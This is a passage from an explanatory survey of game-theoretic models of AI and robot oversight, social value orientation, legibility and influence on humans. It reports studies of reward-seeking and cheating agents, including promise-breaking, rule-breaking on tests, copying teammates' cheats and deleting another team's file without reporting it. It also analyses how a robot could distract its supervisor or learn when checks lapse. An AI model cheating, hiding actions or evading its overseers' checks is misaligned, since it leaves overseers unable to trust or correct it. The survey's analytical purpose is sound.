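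After each of 80 rounds of training, a controller picks one of eight sets of rewards for the next round. It favours sets that have led to high value on separate problems, but keeps trying sets whose value is still uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues count a hallucination whenever the solver submits a wrong program, and measure hallucinations as a share of all samples.

| Training method | Hallucinations at the end |
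|---|---|
| Rewards adapted during training | 28.6% |
| Fixed rewards, default set | 59.8% |
| Fixed rewards for right and wrong only | 60.8% |
| Solver trained without an auditor | 62.2% |

The rate before training was 61.9%, so only the adaptive method made much difference. Its final rate was 52% lower than that of the best alternative. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of 400 programming problems, its rate was 56.75%, which is 32% lower than the 84% for the solver with fixed right-or-wrong rewards.

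A solver can also reduce its hallucinations by declining to answer, and one that always declined would have none. On LiveCodeBench, the adaptively trained solver declined so often that it solved fewer problems than the one with fixed right-or-wrong rewards. It also did worse there than the model the designers had started from, as measured by their own scale of values. The programs it did submit were correct more often than any other model's, so it had learned to some extent which problems to decline. But the researchers trained each version only once, so some of the difference could be luck. The comparison doesn't test the equilibrium formulas, so the results give more support to changing the rewards during training than to the formulas.

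### Play or ask, trust or oversee

In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), the human can act only if the AI agent lets them, whereas the supervisor and the auditor can both act on what they find. At each step, the agent's fixed, already trained policy proposes an action. A separate layer decides whether to carry out the action ("play") or to ask, and at the same moment the human decides whether to trust or to oversee.

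| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | Proposed action goes ahead | Proposed action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | Proposed action goes ahead | Human may replace the action or shut the agent down |

If the agent plays, the human can't override it. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to model situations in which forcing an intervention is impractical or impossible, and to isolate what would make an agent defer of its own accord. In the supervision game, a check deters the robot because the supervisor can stop it. Here, overseeing an agent that plays takes up the human's time and changes nothing, so no rate of oversight deters the agent, and safety depends entirely on payoffs that make it ask.

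The off-switch game gave a robot a reason to ask by making it uncertain about what the human wanted. Overman and Bayati rely instead on the structure of the payoffs over a whole sequence of steps. They assume a Markov potential game, which is like a Markov decision process with two players. In a potential game, a single function, Φ, tracks both players' incentives. Whenever one player alone changes policy, that player's expected total reward, V, changes by exactly as much as Φ. It follows that

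V_agent = Φ + U_agent(human's policy)

V_human = Φ + U_human(agent's policy)

Each player's U depends only on what the other player does, so players cannot affect their own U. Every game with identical payoffs is a potential game, with Φ equal to the shared payoff and both U terms equal to zero. Some games with different payoffs are also potential games, such as those in which drivers choose routes and slow each other down.

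Overman and Bayati also need what they call the ask-burden assumption, that U_human doesn't fall when the agent switches from asking to playing. This means that, apart from the shared part, the human gets no benefit from being asked.

Their first theorem then says that if the agent gains by playing instead of asking in some state, the human doesn't lose by it. The proof takes three steps, with Δ standing for the change caused by the switch:

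1. The human's policy hasn't changed, so U_agent hasn't either, and ΔV_agent = ΔΦ. If the agent gains, Φ has risen.
2. For the human, ΔV_human = ΔΦ + ΔU_human.
3. The first term is positive and, by the ask-burden assumption, the second isn't negative. So the human gains too.

The theorem compares playing with asking, and doesn't show that the action is safe. If the human is trusting when the agent proposes something dangerous, the action goes ahead whether the agent plays or asks, and playing only spares them both a question that wouldn't have changed the outcome.

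Safety enters with the second theorem, for which both players receive the same reward at each step:

−λ if an unsafe action goes ahead, −c_ask if the agent asks, −c_over if the human oversees

Let Π_safe be the set of joint policies under which no unsafe action goes ahead, and C(π) the expected discounted cost of asking and overseeing under a joint policy π. If Π_safe isn't empty, it contains a policy π* with the lowest C. By the theorem, neither player can lower C by changing only its own part of π*, unless the change lets an unsafe action through.

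### Two equilibria at the edge of the lava

Overman and Bayati tried this in a simulated grid. They trained the agent's policy on a map without hazards, then put lava in three places along its route to the goal. The penalty was 50 for entering lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. The shared payoffs for one step that would take the agent into lava, ignoring later steps, are as follows.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
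|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −50 | −50.1 |
| Agent asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

This matrix has two pure equilibria. In one, the agent asks and the human oversees. In the other, the agent plays, the human trusts and they enter the lava, because neither can prevent it alone and trying to do so lowers the payoff by 0.1. This is the same coordination problem as with the coffee and the heavy parcel, but with a much worse outcome, and it remains however large λ is.

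A large λ makes the bad equilibrium easy to escape. Asking is better than playing once the human oversees more than 0.1/50, or 0.2%, of the time. In the simulation, both players started by intervening about half the time, and learning led them to the good equilibrium. The violation rate fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and each player's intervention rate fell to 28.2%. The simulated human didn't know the way to the goal. When overseeing, it only picked a random action that avoided the lava.

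A more realistic test used 144 scenarios in which an assistant uses software tools on vague instructions, such as to place a first trade on an exchange when the user hasn't said what to buy or how much. One language model learned to choose whether to play or ask, and another learned to choose whether to trust or oversee. The results are averages over ten runs.

| | Risky states | Safe states |
|---|---|---|
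| Agent asks | 99.4% | 3.9% |
| "Human" oversees | 99.8% | 2.7% |

The two models learned to do this without communicating, using only the shared reward. But no people took part, and people are less dependable. In Anthropic's coding study, testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they were shown. If a person intervened that rarely in the grid, its penalties would still favor asking, with an expected reward of about −43 compared with −50 for playing, but 86% of the steps into lava would go ahead.

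### When real payoffs meet the condition

The errand with a strict supervisor isn't a potential game. If the robot chooses the risky plan and the supervisor isn't checking, the supervisor gains 18.165 by starting to check. The robot then gains 5.74 by switching to the safe plan, the supervisor gains 0.95 by no longer checking, and the robot gains 4.26 by returning to the risky plan. These changes lead back to the starting point, so Φ would have to rise by the sum of the gains, about 29, and also stay the same.

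Every inspection game has such a cycle and therefore no pure equilibrium. Since a potential game with finitely many options always has one, the first theorem doesn't apply to a robot that saves effort by breaking a rule when unwatched. If such a robot could follow its one-tray plan without asking, it would gain 4.26 and its supervisor would lose 20.

Overman and Bayati treat their conditions as specifications for whoever designs the layer that chooses between playing and asking. They don't claim that real payoffs already meet them. The layer never receives the reward for the original task, so it has no private gain to protect. A designer who controls all of the layer's training could meet the conditions, but this is harder if the robot's owner also rewards it for the number of deliveries. The designer must also be able to specify which actions are unsafe in every state, which for the errand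 means knowing whether the supervisor is strict.

They also work out how the guarantee weakens if each player has a small private reward of at most κ per step. When the agent switches to playing, the human loses at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With the grid's γ of 0.99, this is 400κ. A private reward of 0.125 per step, hardly more than the penalty for one question, therefore allows a loss of 50, as much as one step into lava. This is a worst case, and in a version of the grid with unequal penalties the two players still learned to avoid the lava completely. But the theorem gives little assurance when the agent's private reward is large.

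### Two robots and one supervisor

Asking a human for input becomes more complicated when several robots share a supervisor. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) extend the off-switch game to two agents. Each agent can choose between two actions or ask a human to choose for it. They call the game corrigible, meaning open to human correction, if its only equilibrium is for both agents to ask.

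One version of the game has a defending agent, such as a program protecting a computer network, and an attacker. Only the defender can ask the human. Much as in the original game, the less reliable the human is, the more uncertain the defender has to be before it asks.

In the version with two robots, both are more willing to ask a more rational human when each robot has a best action whatever the other does. But if they think they may be in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where each robot's best action depends on the other's, then for some combinations of beliefs a robot becomes less inclined to ask as the human becomes more rational. The model doesn't penalize asking, and Dable-Heath and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that asks every time can hardly be called autonomous.

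### Corner-cutting by trained agents

All these games assume that a machine will cut corners if its payoffs favour it. A robot that plans by adding up payoffs will do so by design, but whether an AI model that has learned its behaviour from rewards will do the same has to be tested.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model does what its developers want or what it believes its grader, the automatic process that scores its work, rewards. The two usually coincide, so the researchers further trained two copies of a model on invented documents in which they conflict. One copy was taught that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while the developer's leadership wants honesty, and the other was taught the reverse. The researchers call the model reward-seeking to the extent that the copies' behavior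 differs in the direction of the grader's supposed preference.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3, a language model, saved at different stages of its reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, and then finds that it can't finish the task without it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives these rates of breaking the promise:

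| Version of the model | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept its promise far more often than the early one when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, and broke it far more often when it believed the opposite. So rewards can secure good conduct, but only for as long as the model believes in the reward. These versions had no safety training, and the results don't show how often the released o3 would break a promise. The researchers varied what the model believed about the grader's preferences, not how likely anyone was to check its work.

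Released models differ greatly in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the high end, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Faisal also describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. As with the delivery on one tray, the agent completed the job by breaking a condition that mattered to someone else.

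Some rule-breaking may come from misunderstanding rather than the pursuit of reward. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that every model it examined sometimes tried to break the rules of its cybersecurity tests. When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. They often said the rules allowed it, which AISI thinks may sometimes be an honest mistake. A model that has misread a rule needs a clearer rule, since it would not learn what the rule is from a heavier penalty. AISI also found no clear link between cheating and capability, and attributes the differences between models largely to how developers train them.

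Agents also learn from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents could see a teammate's cheat that had passed, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated, about the same as the 33% who cheated without an example. Most agents copied even a cheat labeled "rejected". In Ishikawa and Fontanari's model, by contrast, citizens copy only those who are doing better than they are, so no one imitates a punished crime. If robots in a fleet can see each other's plans, stopping one of them may not deter the rest.

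These agents all worked in software, where shortcuts may be easier to find than they are for a robot moving parcels through a corridor, and where people may be less likely to notice them. The results show that training by reward can lead a machine to cut corners even when nobody programmed it to save effort, which is a reason to test robots trained in the same way. But the published cheating rates can't be used in the formula for the trust boundary, because it requires the robot's gain from cutting corners and its loss if somebody stops it. To estimate those from behaviour, a tester would have to vary how often the robot is checked and record the checking rate at which it stops taking the risky plan.

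## Which models let a robot deal with partners and rivals by one method?

The supervision game describes a robot and the person who checks its work. While working, the robot may also meet a pedestrian who wants to cross first, a colleague who needs help, or a thief who wants to know what it is carrying. Roboticists have looked for single methods that cover such different encounters. Some methods change how much weight the robot gives to the other person's payoff. Others control what observers can learn from the robot's actions, or steer people towards choices that reveal what they want.

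### An angle between selfishness and altruism

Social value orientation is a measure from psychology of how much people care about somebody else's result compared with their own. Researchers write it as an angle θ. A player with this angle maximises

cos θ × own payoff + sin θ × the other's payoff

At 0° the player counts only its own payoff, at 45° it counts both players' payoffs equally, and at 90° it counts only the other player's. At negative angles it gains from the other player's losses.

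Kalai and Kalai split a game into a shared part and an opposed part. Two players at 45° play only the shared part, and two players at −45° play only the opposed part, with payoffs scaled by a constant factor in both cases.

*The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (Calderone and Oishi, 2024) credits Schwarting and colleagues with bringing social value orientation into robotics in 2019. Schwarting's group estimated human drivers' orientation angles from how they moved in highway merges and in left turns across oncoming traffic. They used the estimates to predict what the drivers would do next and to plan a self-driving car's path.

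### Who crosses first

*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a crossing game in which one player controls a pedestrian and the other a car. Their paths cross, and the players can change only their speed. Each starts with 50 points and loses about 17 for every second of accelerating or braking. The first to cross gains 50. If they collide, the pedestrian ends up with −150 and the car with −100.

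If one player brakes for a second to let the other pass at a steady speed, the one who goes first ends with 100 points and the one who brakes ends with 33. A robot car would value the two outcomes as follows.

| Car's angle | Going first | Yielding |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 103 | 79 |
| 45° | 94 | 94 |
| 60° | 79 | 103 |

If the car and the pedestrian are both at 30°, each wants to go first and they may collide. If both are at 60°, each waits for the other. If one is at 30° and the other at 60°, they agree on who should go first.

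Yang and colleagues recorded 3,456 games between 96 people. In the best-scoring games, the two players' estimated angles soon added up to about 90°, but in collisions the sum stayed below 90°.

A sum of 90° can't be the whole explanation, because two players at 45° also have that sum and neither minds who goes first. Yang and colleagues found that people usually let the player with a head start in position or speed go first, and that the car had another advantage because it loses less in a collision. Programs that ignored such advantages consistently scored lower when they played against copies of themselves.

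The angles are also a weaker measure of people's values than their name suggests, because Yang and colleagues calculate them from speeds. The tangent of a player's angle is the estimated reward to the other player divided by the estimated reward to the player. If each speed is scaled for the player's role, as seems intended, the product of the two tangents depends only on how far each player's current speed is from the average. Two angles between 0° and 90° add up to 90° exactly when this product is 1, which happens when one player is as much above the average speed as the other is below it. A sum of 90° is therefore a reasonable sign that one player is making room for the other, but a pedestrian who slows down out of fear gets the same angle as one who slows down out of kindness.

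In a third of their games, participants unknowingly played against a robot. The robot aimed for an angle of 60° (yielding), 45° (neutral) or 30° (aggressive), and committed to rushing or stopping once both players were close to the crossing. The researchers used it to expose people to varied opponents, not to find out which angle works best.

In their main test, they instructed a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to follow the patterns they had found, then trained a small, fast program to copy its decisions. When 24 new people played against this program, the two players' combined score was nearly four times as high as with a program copied from the uninstructed model, and 43% higher than between two people. But it was only 12% higher than with a program copied from a model told to put avoiding collisions first. The combined score with that cautious program must therefore have been about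 28% higher than between two people, so most of the improvement over the uninstructed model could come from caution alone.

### Too much consideration

It may seem that two players who care more about each other will always get along better. Calderone and Oishi show that this can go badly wrong. For a simple illustration, suppose two people are about to pass in a corridor with a sideways gap of 10 cm between them. They step aside by x and y centimetres. Stepping aside is a nuisance and a wider gap is a benefit, so the first person's cost is

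3x² − (10 + x + y)²

and the second person's is the same with 3y² in place of 3x². If both have the same angle, the equilibrium is as follows.

| Angle of both people | Each steps aside by |
|---|---|
| 0° | 10 cm |
| 14° | 25 cm |
| 22° | 73 cm |
| 26.6° | no limit |

When both are selfish, each adds half a centimetre for every extra centimetre the other adds, so the steps soon settle. At 26.6° each adds a full centimetre, and the steps never settle.

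Calderone and Oishi prove that such runaway equilibria can occur at isolated levels of cooperation whenever costs are quadratic, as they are here. In their simulation, two agents cross paths at right angles. When both agents' cooperation angles are set to 22.5°, they move almost as they would if they were selfish. But the equilibrium grows without limit at about 38° and again at about 57°, on either side of 45°, where each agent weighs the other's costs as much as its own. A designer trying out different angles could choose one of these by accident.

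The steps become infinite partly because the formula rewards extra distance without limit. Real corridors have walls, and people don't care whether a passer-by is five metres away or six. But the table also shows people stepping aside seven times as far at 22° as at 0°, and a robot that did this would look strange well before its steps became infinite.

In *Non-Normalized Shared-Constraint Dynamic Games for Human-Robot Collaboration with Asymmetric Responsibility*, Pustilnik and Borrelli (2025) leave the payoffs unchanged and divide responsibility for safety between the players. A person and a robot carry a three-metre load past obstacles, and a number α sets the person's share of the effort to keep it clear. In one simulation, the person followed a fixed path with random wobbles and ignored the robot. When responsibility was equal (α = 0.5), the pair avoided the obstacles in 59.5% of 200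 runs. This rose to 71.5% at α = 0.3 and 75% at α = 0.05. The robot used slightly less effort when it had more responsibility, because it reacted early instead of waiting for the person to help. The method still failed in a quarter of runs at α = 0.05, so it is far from ready for real use.

### What observers can learn

A robot can also keep its payoffs and change what its actions give away. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, consider an observer who knows which goals the robot might have but has imperfect sensors, which give the same reading for several different actions. A plan is k-ambiguous if at least k goals are still possible when it ends, and j-legible if at most j are. One search procedure finds both kinds:

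1. Start with the robot's actual state and the set of states the observer considers possible.
2. For each action the robot could take, work out its next state and the sensor reading. Keep only the states that the observer could reconcile with that reading.
3. Favour actions that bring the robot closer to its goal. If the observer is hostile, also favour those that bring the observer's possible states closer to decoy goals. If the observer is friendly, favour those that move them away from the wrong goals.
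4. Stop when the robot has reached its goal and the number of goals still possible is within the limit.

Only the preferences in step 3 and the limit in step 4 depend on whether the observer is a friend or an enemy.

Kulkarni and colleagues tested the procedure on 35 planning problems. In the block-stacking problems, ambiguous plans averaged 9.3 steps and legible ones 6.9, because the robot took extra steps to confuse the observer. Legible plans took longer to find, at 204 seconds compared with 32, and three of the 15 problems had no legible plan. In the problems about moving goods around a store, though, legible plans were quicker to find.

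The observer in this model interprets the readings only after the robot has finished, so a plan can count as legible even if it leaves a colleague confused until the last step. Legible motion, by contrast, is meant to reveal the goal early.

Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, extend the method to a friend and an enemy who watch at the same time. In their example, a truck has to deliver two of four packages, two of which are at factory A and two at factory B. There are six possible pairs. The friend has a barcode database that shows which factory a package came from, while the enemy can't tell any of the packages apart. The goal difference of a plan is

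(goals the enemy considers possible − goals the friend considers possible) / (number of goals − 1)

| Truck loads | Possible pairs for friend | Possible pairs for enemy | Goal difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One package from each factory | 4 | 6 | 0.4 |
| Both packages from A | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The best score is 1, which means the friend knows the goal and the enemy has ruled nothing out. If both had the same sensors, the score would always be 0. A truck whose customer wants one package from each factory can score at most 0.4 here, so its task limits how clear it can be.

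If a plan leaves the enemy with at least k possible goals and the friend with at most j, the enemy's chance of guessing the right one is at most 1/k and the friend's is at least 1/j. These bounds hold only if all goals were equally likely beforehand. An enemy who knows that nine orders in ten are for the two packages at A can guess that goal and usually be right, even after learning little from the truck.

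On three sets of harder problems with five possible goals each, Kulkarni and colleagues achieved average goal differences of 0.24 to 0.36. This beats planners that consider only one of the observers, but it means the enemy was left with only about one more possible goal than the friend.

### Choices that reveal a person's goal

A robot may also need to work out a person's goal. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026), the robot looks for critical decision points, situations where people with different goals would do different things next. For each possible goal, it predicts how likely the person is to take each action. It then adds up the differences between these predictions over all pairs of goals. The larger the total, the more the robot can learn from the person's next move.

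Suppose a person is making either a salad or a stew, and the robot considers both equally likely. Both need kale, so fetching it doesn't show which dish the person is making. Once all the ingredients are on the counter, the person has to put the kale in the bowl or the pan. If a salad maker would choose the bowl 90% of the time and a stew maker 10%, seeing the kale go into the bowl raises the probability of salad to 90%. The robot can find out sooner by fetching the other shared ingredients itself.

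The planner looks up to four moves ahead, alternating between the robot and the person. It favours moves that would be useful for many recipes and that lead to informative choices. The robot makes the first planned move, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule after the person responds, and plans again.

In simulations with 30 recipes, a meal needed at least 18.7 steps on average. The pair took 0.7 extra steps with this method, 7.0 with a robot that maximised the information it expected to gain, and 11.0 with one that inferred the goal without trying to steer the person. The simulated people followed valid sequences for the same 30 recipes on which the researchers had trained the robot's goal predictor, so they were unusually easy for the robot to predict. The researchers tried only two meals on a real robot, with one of themselves as the partner. This method needed one and three extra steps,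 compared with seven to ten for the alternatives.

Ghose and colleagues used the same idea in hide-and-seek, where a robot has to infer the strategy of a hider it can't always see. The robot caught the hider sooner by going to places likely to reveal more about the hider than by searching at random or heading straight for it whenever it was visible.

The method assumes that the person has a fixed goal and doesn't try to conceal it. This is reasonable for a cook but doubtful for someone playing hide-and-seek. A hider who understood the method could plan ambiguously, choosing moves that fit several strategies. The results therefore show that the method works against a rival who is trying to escape, but they don't show whether it works against one who also tries to conceal their goal.

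### Influence that wears off

People also change their behaviour when a robot keeps trying to influence them. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that nudges into a lane so that the driver behind slows down. This works the first few times, but later the driver may speed up to block the car.

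Suppose a pushy merge saves the car 3 seconds if the driver yields and delays it by 2 if the driver doesn't. The driver yields 90% of the time at first, but this falls by ten percentage points after each pushy merge and recovers by ten, up to 90%, each time the car waits. Over ten encounters, the car saves an average of 2.5 seconds in total if it always pushes in and 12.5 if it alternates between pushing and waiting. But a car that assumes the driver never changes will always push in, because it expects to save 25 seconds that way.

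Sagheb and colleagues treat a person's strategy as a hidden state that the robot's behaviour can change. The robot considers several models of how people adapt, updates their probabilities, and chooses actions for their long-term effect. In studies with 11 people near a drone and 20 in a driving simulator, it kept influencing people across more than 25 interactions better than earlier methods did.

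### Compared with monitoring

Checking a robot's plans makes it more likely to be penalized for breaking a rule, whereas changing its angle would make the rule affect its choices even when nobody checks. In the supervision game of Sengupta and colleagues, using the tray unwatched leaves the robot 4.26 better off and a strict supervisor 20 worse off. The robot therefore makes two trips unwatched if 20 sin θ is greater than 4.26 cos θ, which requires an angle above 12°. At 6°, the supervisor has to check 27% of plans, compared with 43% for a selfish robot. If the robot thinks its supervisor is as likely to be lenient as strict, it needs an angle of 23° to make two trips unwatched.

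A robot that is even a little considerate could thus need much less checking, but a supervisor who rents a robot usually can't set its angle or easily observe it. A selfish robot that expects checks on 43% of its plans makes two trips every time, just as a considerate one does.

A robot that plans for observers can affect how much people learn by checking what it does. Kulkarni and colleagues demonstrated this with a robot that adds sugar to a cup. To make a person nearby think it could be adding salt, the robot asks them to stir something and picks up an unlabelled container of sugar while they are distracted. To make its action clear, it asks them to pass the labelled sugar, which gets their attention.

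In the supervision game, only the supervisor decides whether to check. The game's rules say the robot doesn't lie about its plan, but it could still distract the supervisor by asking them to go and stir something. If the robot could avoid half of the supervisor's checks this way without any loss to itself, a strict supervisor would have to schedule checks on 85% of plans to deter it.

Steering people towards choices that reveal something about them could help both sides. A robot that doesn't know whether its supervisor is strict could put the parcel down next to the coffee and see whether the supervisor moves it. The robot loses much less this way than by proposing the one-tray plan and having it rejected. But a robot could use the same method to find out when its supervisor tends to look away.

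### One number for the whole spectrum

Social value orientation describes a player rather than an interaction, so it does not measure how cooperative or adversarial the interaction is. Two selfish players, each with an angle of 0°, are a perfect team if they both want the coffee and the parcel delivered as soon as possible, because their payoffs are the same, but they are pure opponents if one is stealing the parcel.

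The angle, like the split into shared and opposed parts, depends on the units of the payoffs. Multiplying all the delivery robot's payoffs by ten would raise the angle it needs in order to make two trips unwatched from 12° to 65°.

The other numbers measure different things. Pustilnik and Borrelli's α divides the work of keeping a load safe between partners who both want it to arrive. The goal difference measures how much more a friend knows than an enemy, and would be 0 for a robot that hid nothing from either. Both are useful settings for a designer who already knows what kind of interaction the robot is in.

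### Acceptable and unacceptable influence

A robot can't entirely avoid influencing people. Sagheb and colleagues point out that a car that always yields may teach drivers to be aggressive around it. They use "influence" only for actions that change a person's strategy and raise the robot's reward. This definition works for engineers, but it leaves out whether the person is better or worse off.

Planning for the long term doesn't fill this gap. In the merging example, the car holds back only because the driver retaliates. If the driver always gave way, the same calculation would make the car push in every time. Calderone and Oishi mention a similar problem in earlier work by Sadigh and colleagues, where a car that planned around its effect on a human driver sometimes learned to cut the driver off.

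A better test is whether the influence would still work if the person knew about it, and whether they would then mind. The cooking robot that fetches the shared ingredients passes, because a cook who knew why it was doing this would probably be glad of the help and put the kale in the same place. The request to stir fails, because it works only if the person doesn't realise it is a distraction.

It is unreasonable to require the observer's consent when the observer is a thief, and few people would object to a truck that hides its cargo from one. But somebody has to decide who counts as hostile, and in the sugar demonstration the person misled is just standing in the kitchen. The owner of a secret recipe may be entitled to keep it secret, but the robot could simply decline to name the ingredients, which wouldn't give anyone a false belief. A guest with an allergy would then at least know to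 ask.

A supervisor's checks can reduce a robot's payoff as much as an enemy's interference, so a planner that classified observers by their effect on that payoff would treat a strict supervisor as an enemy. The designer therefore has to specify in advance that the people responsible for the robot's work never count as hostile observers, no matter how often they reject its plans.
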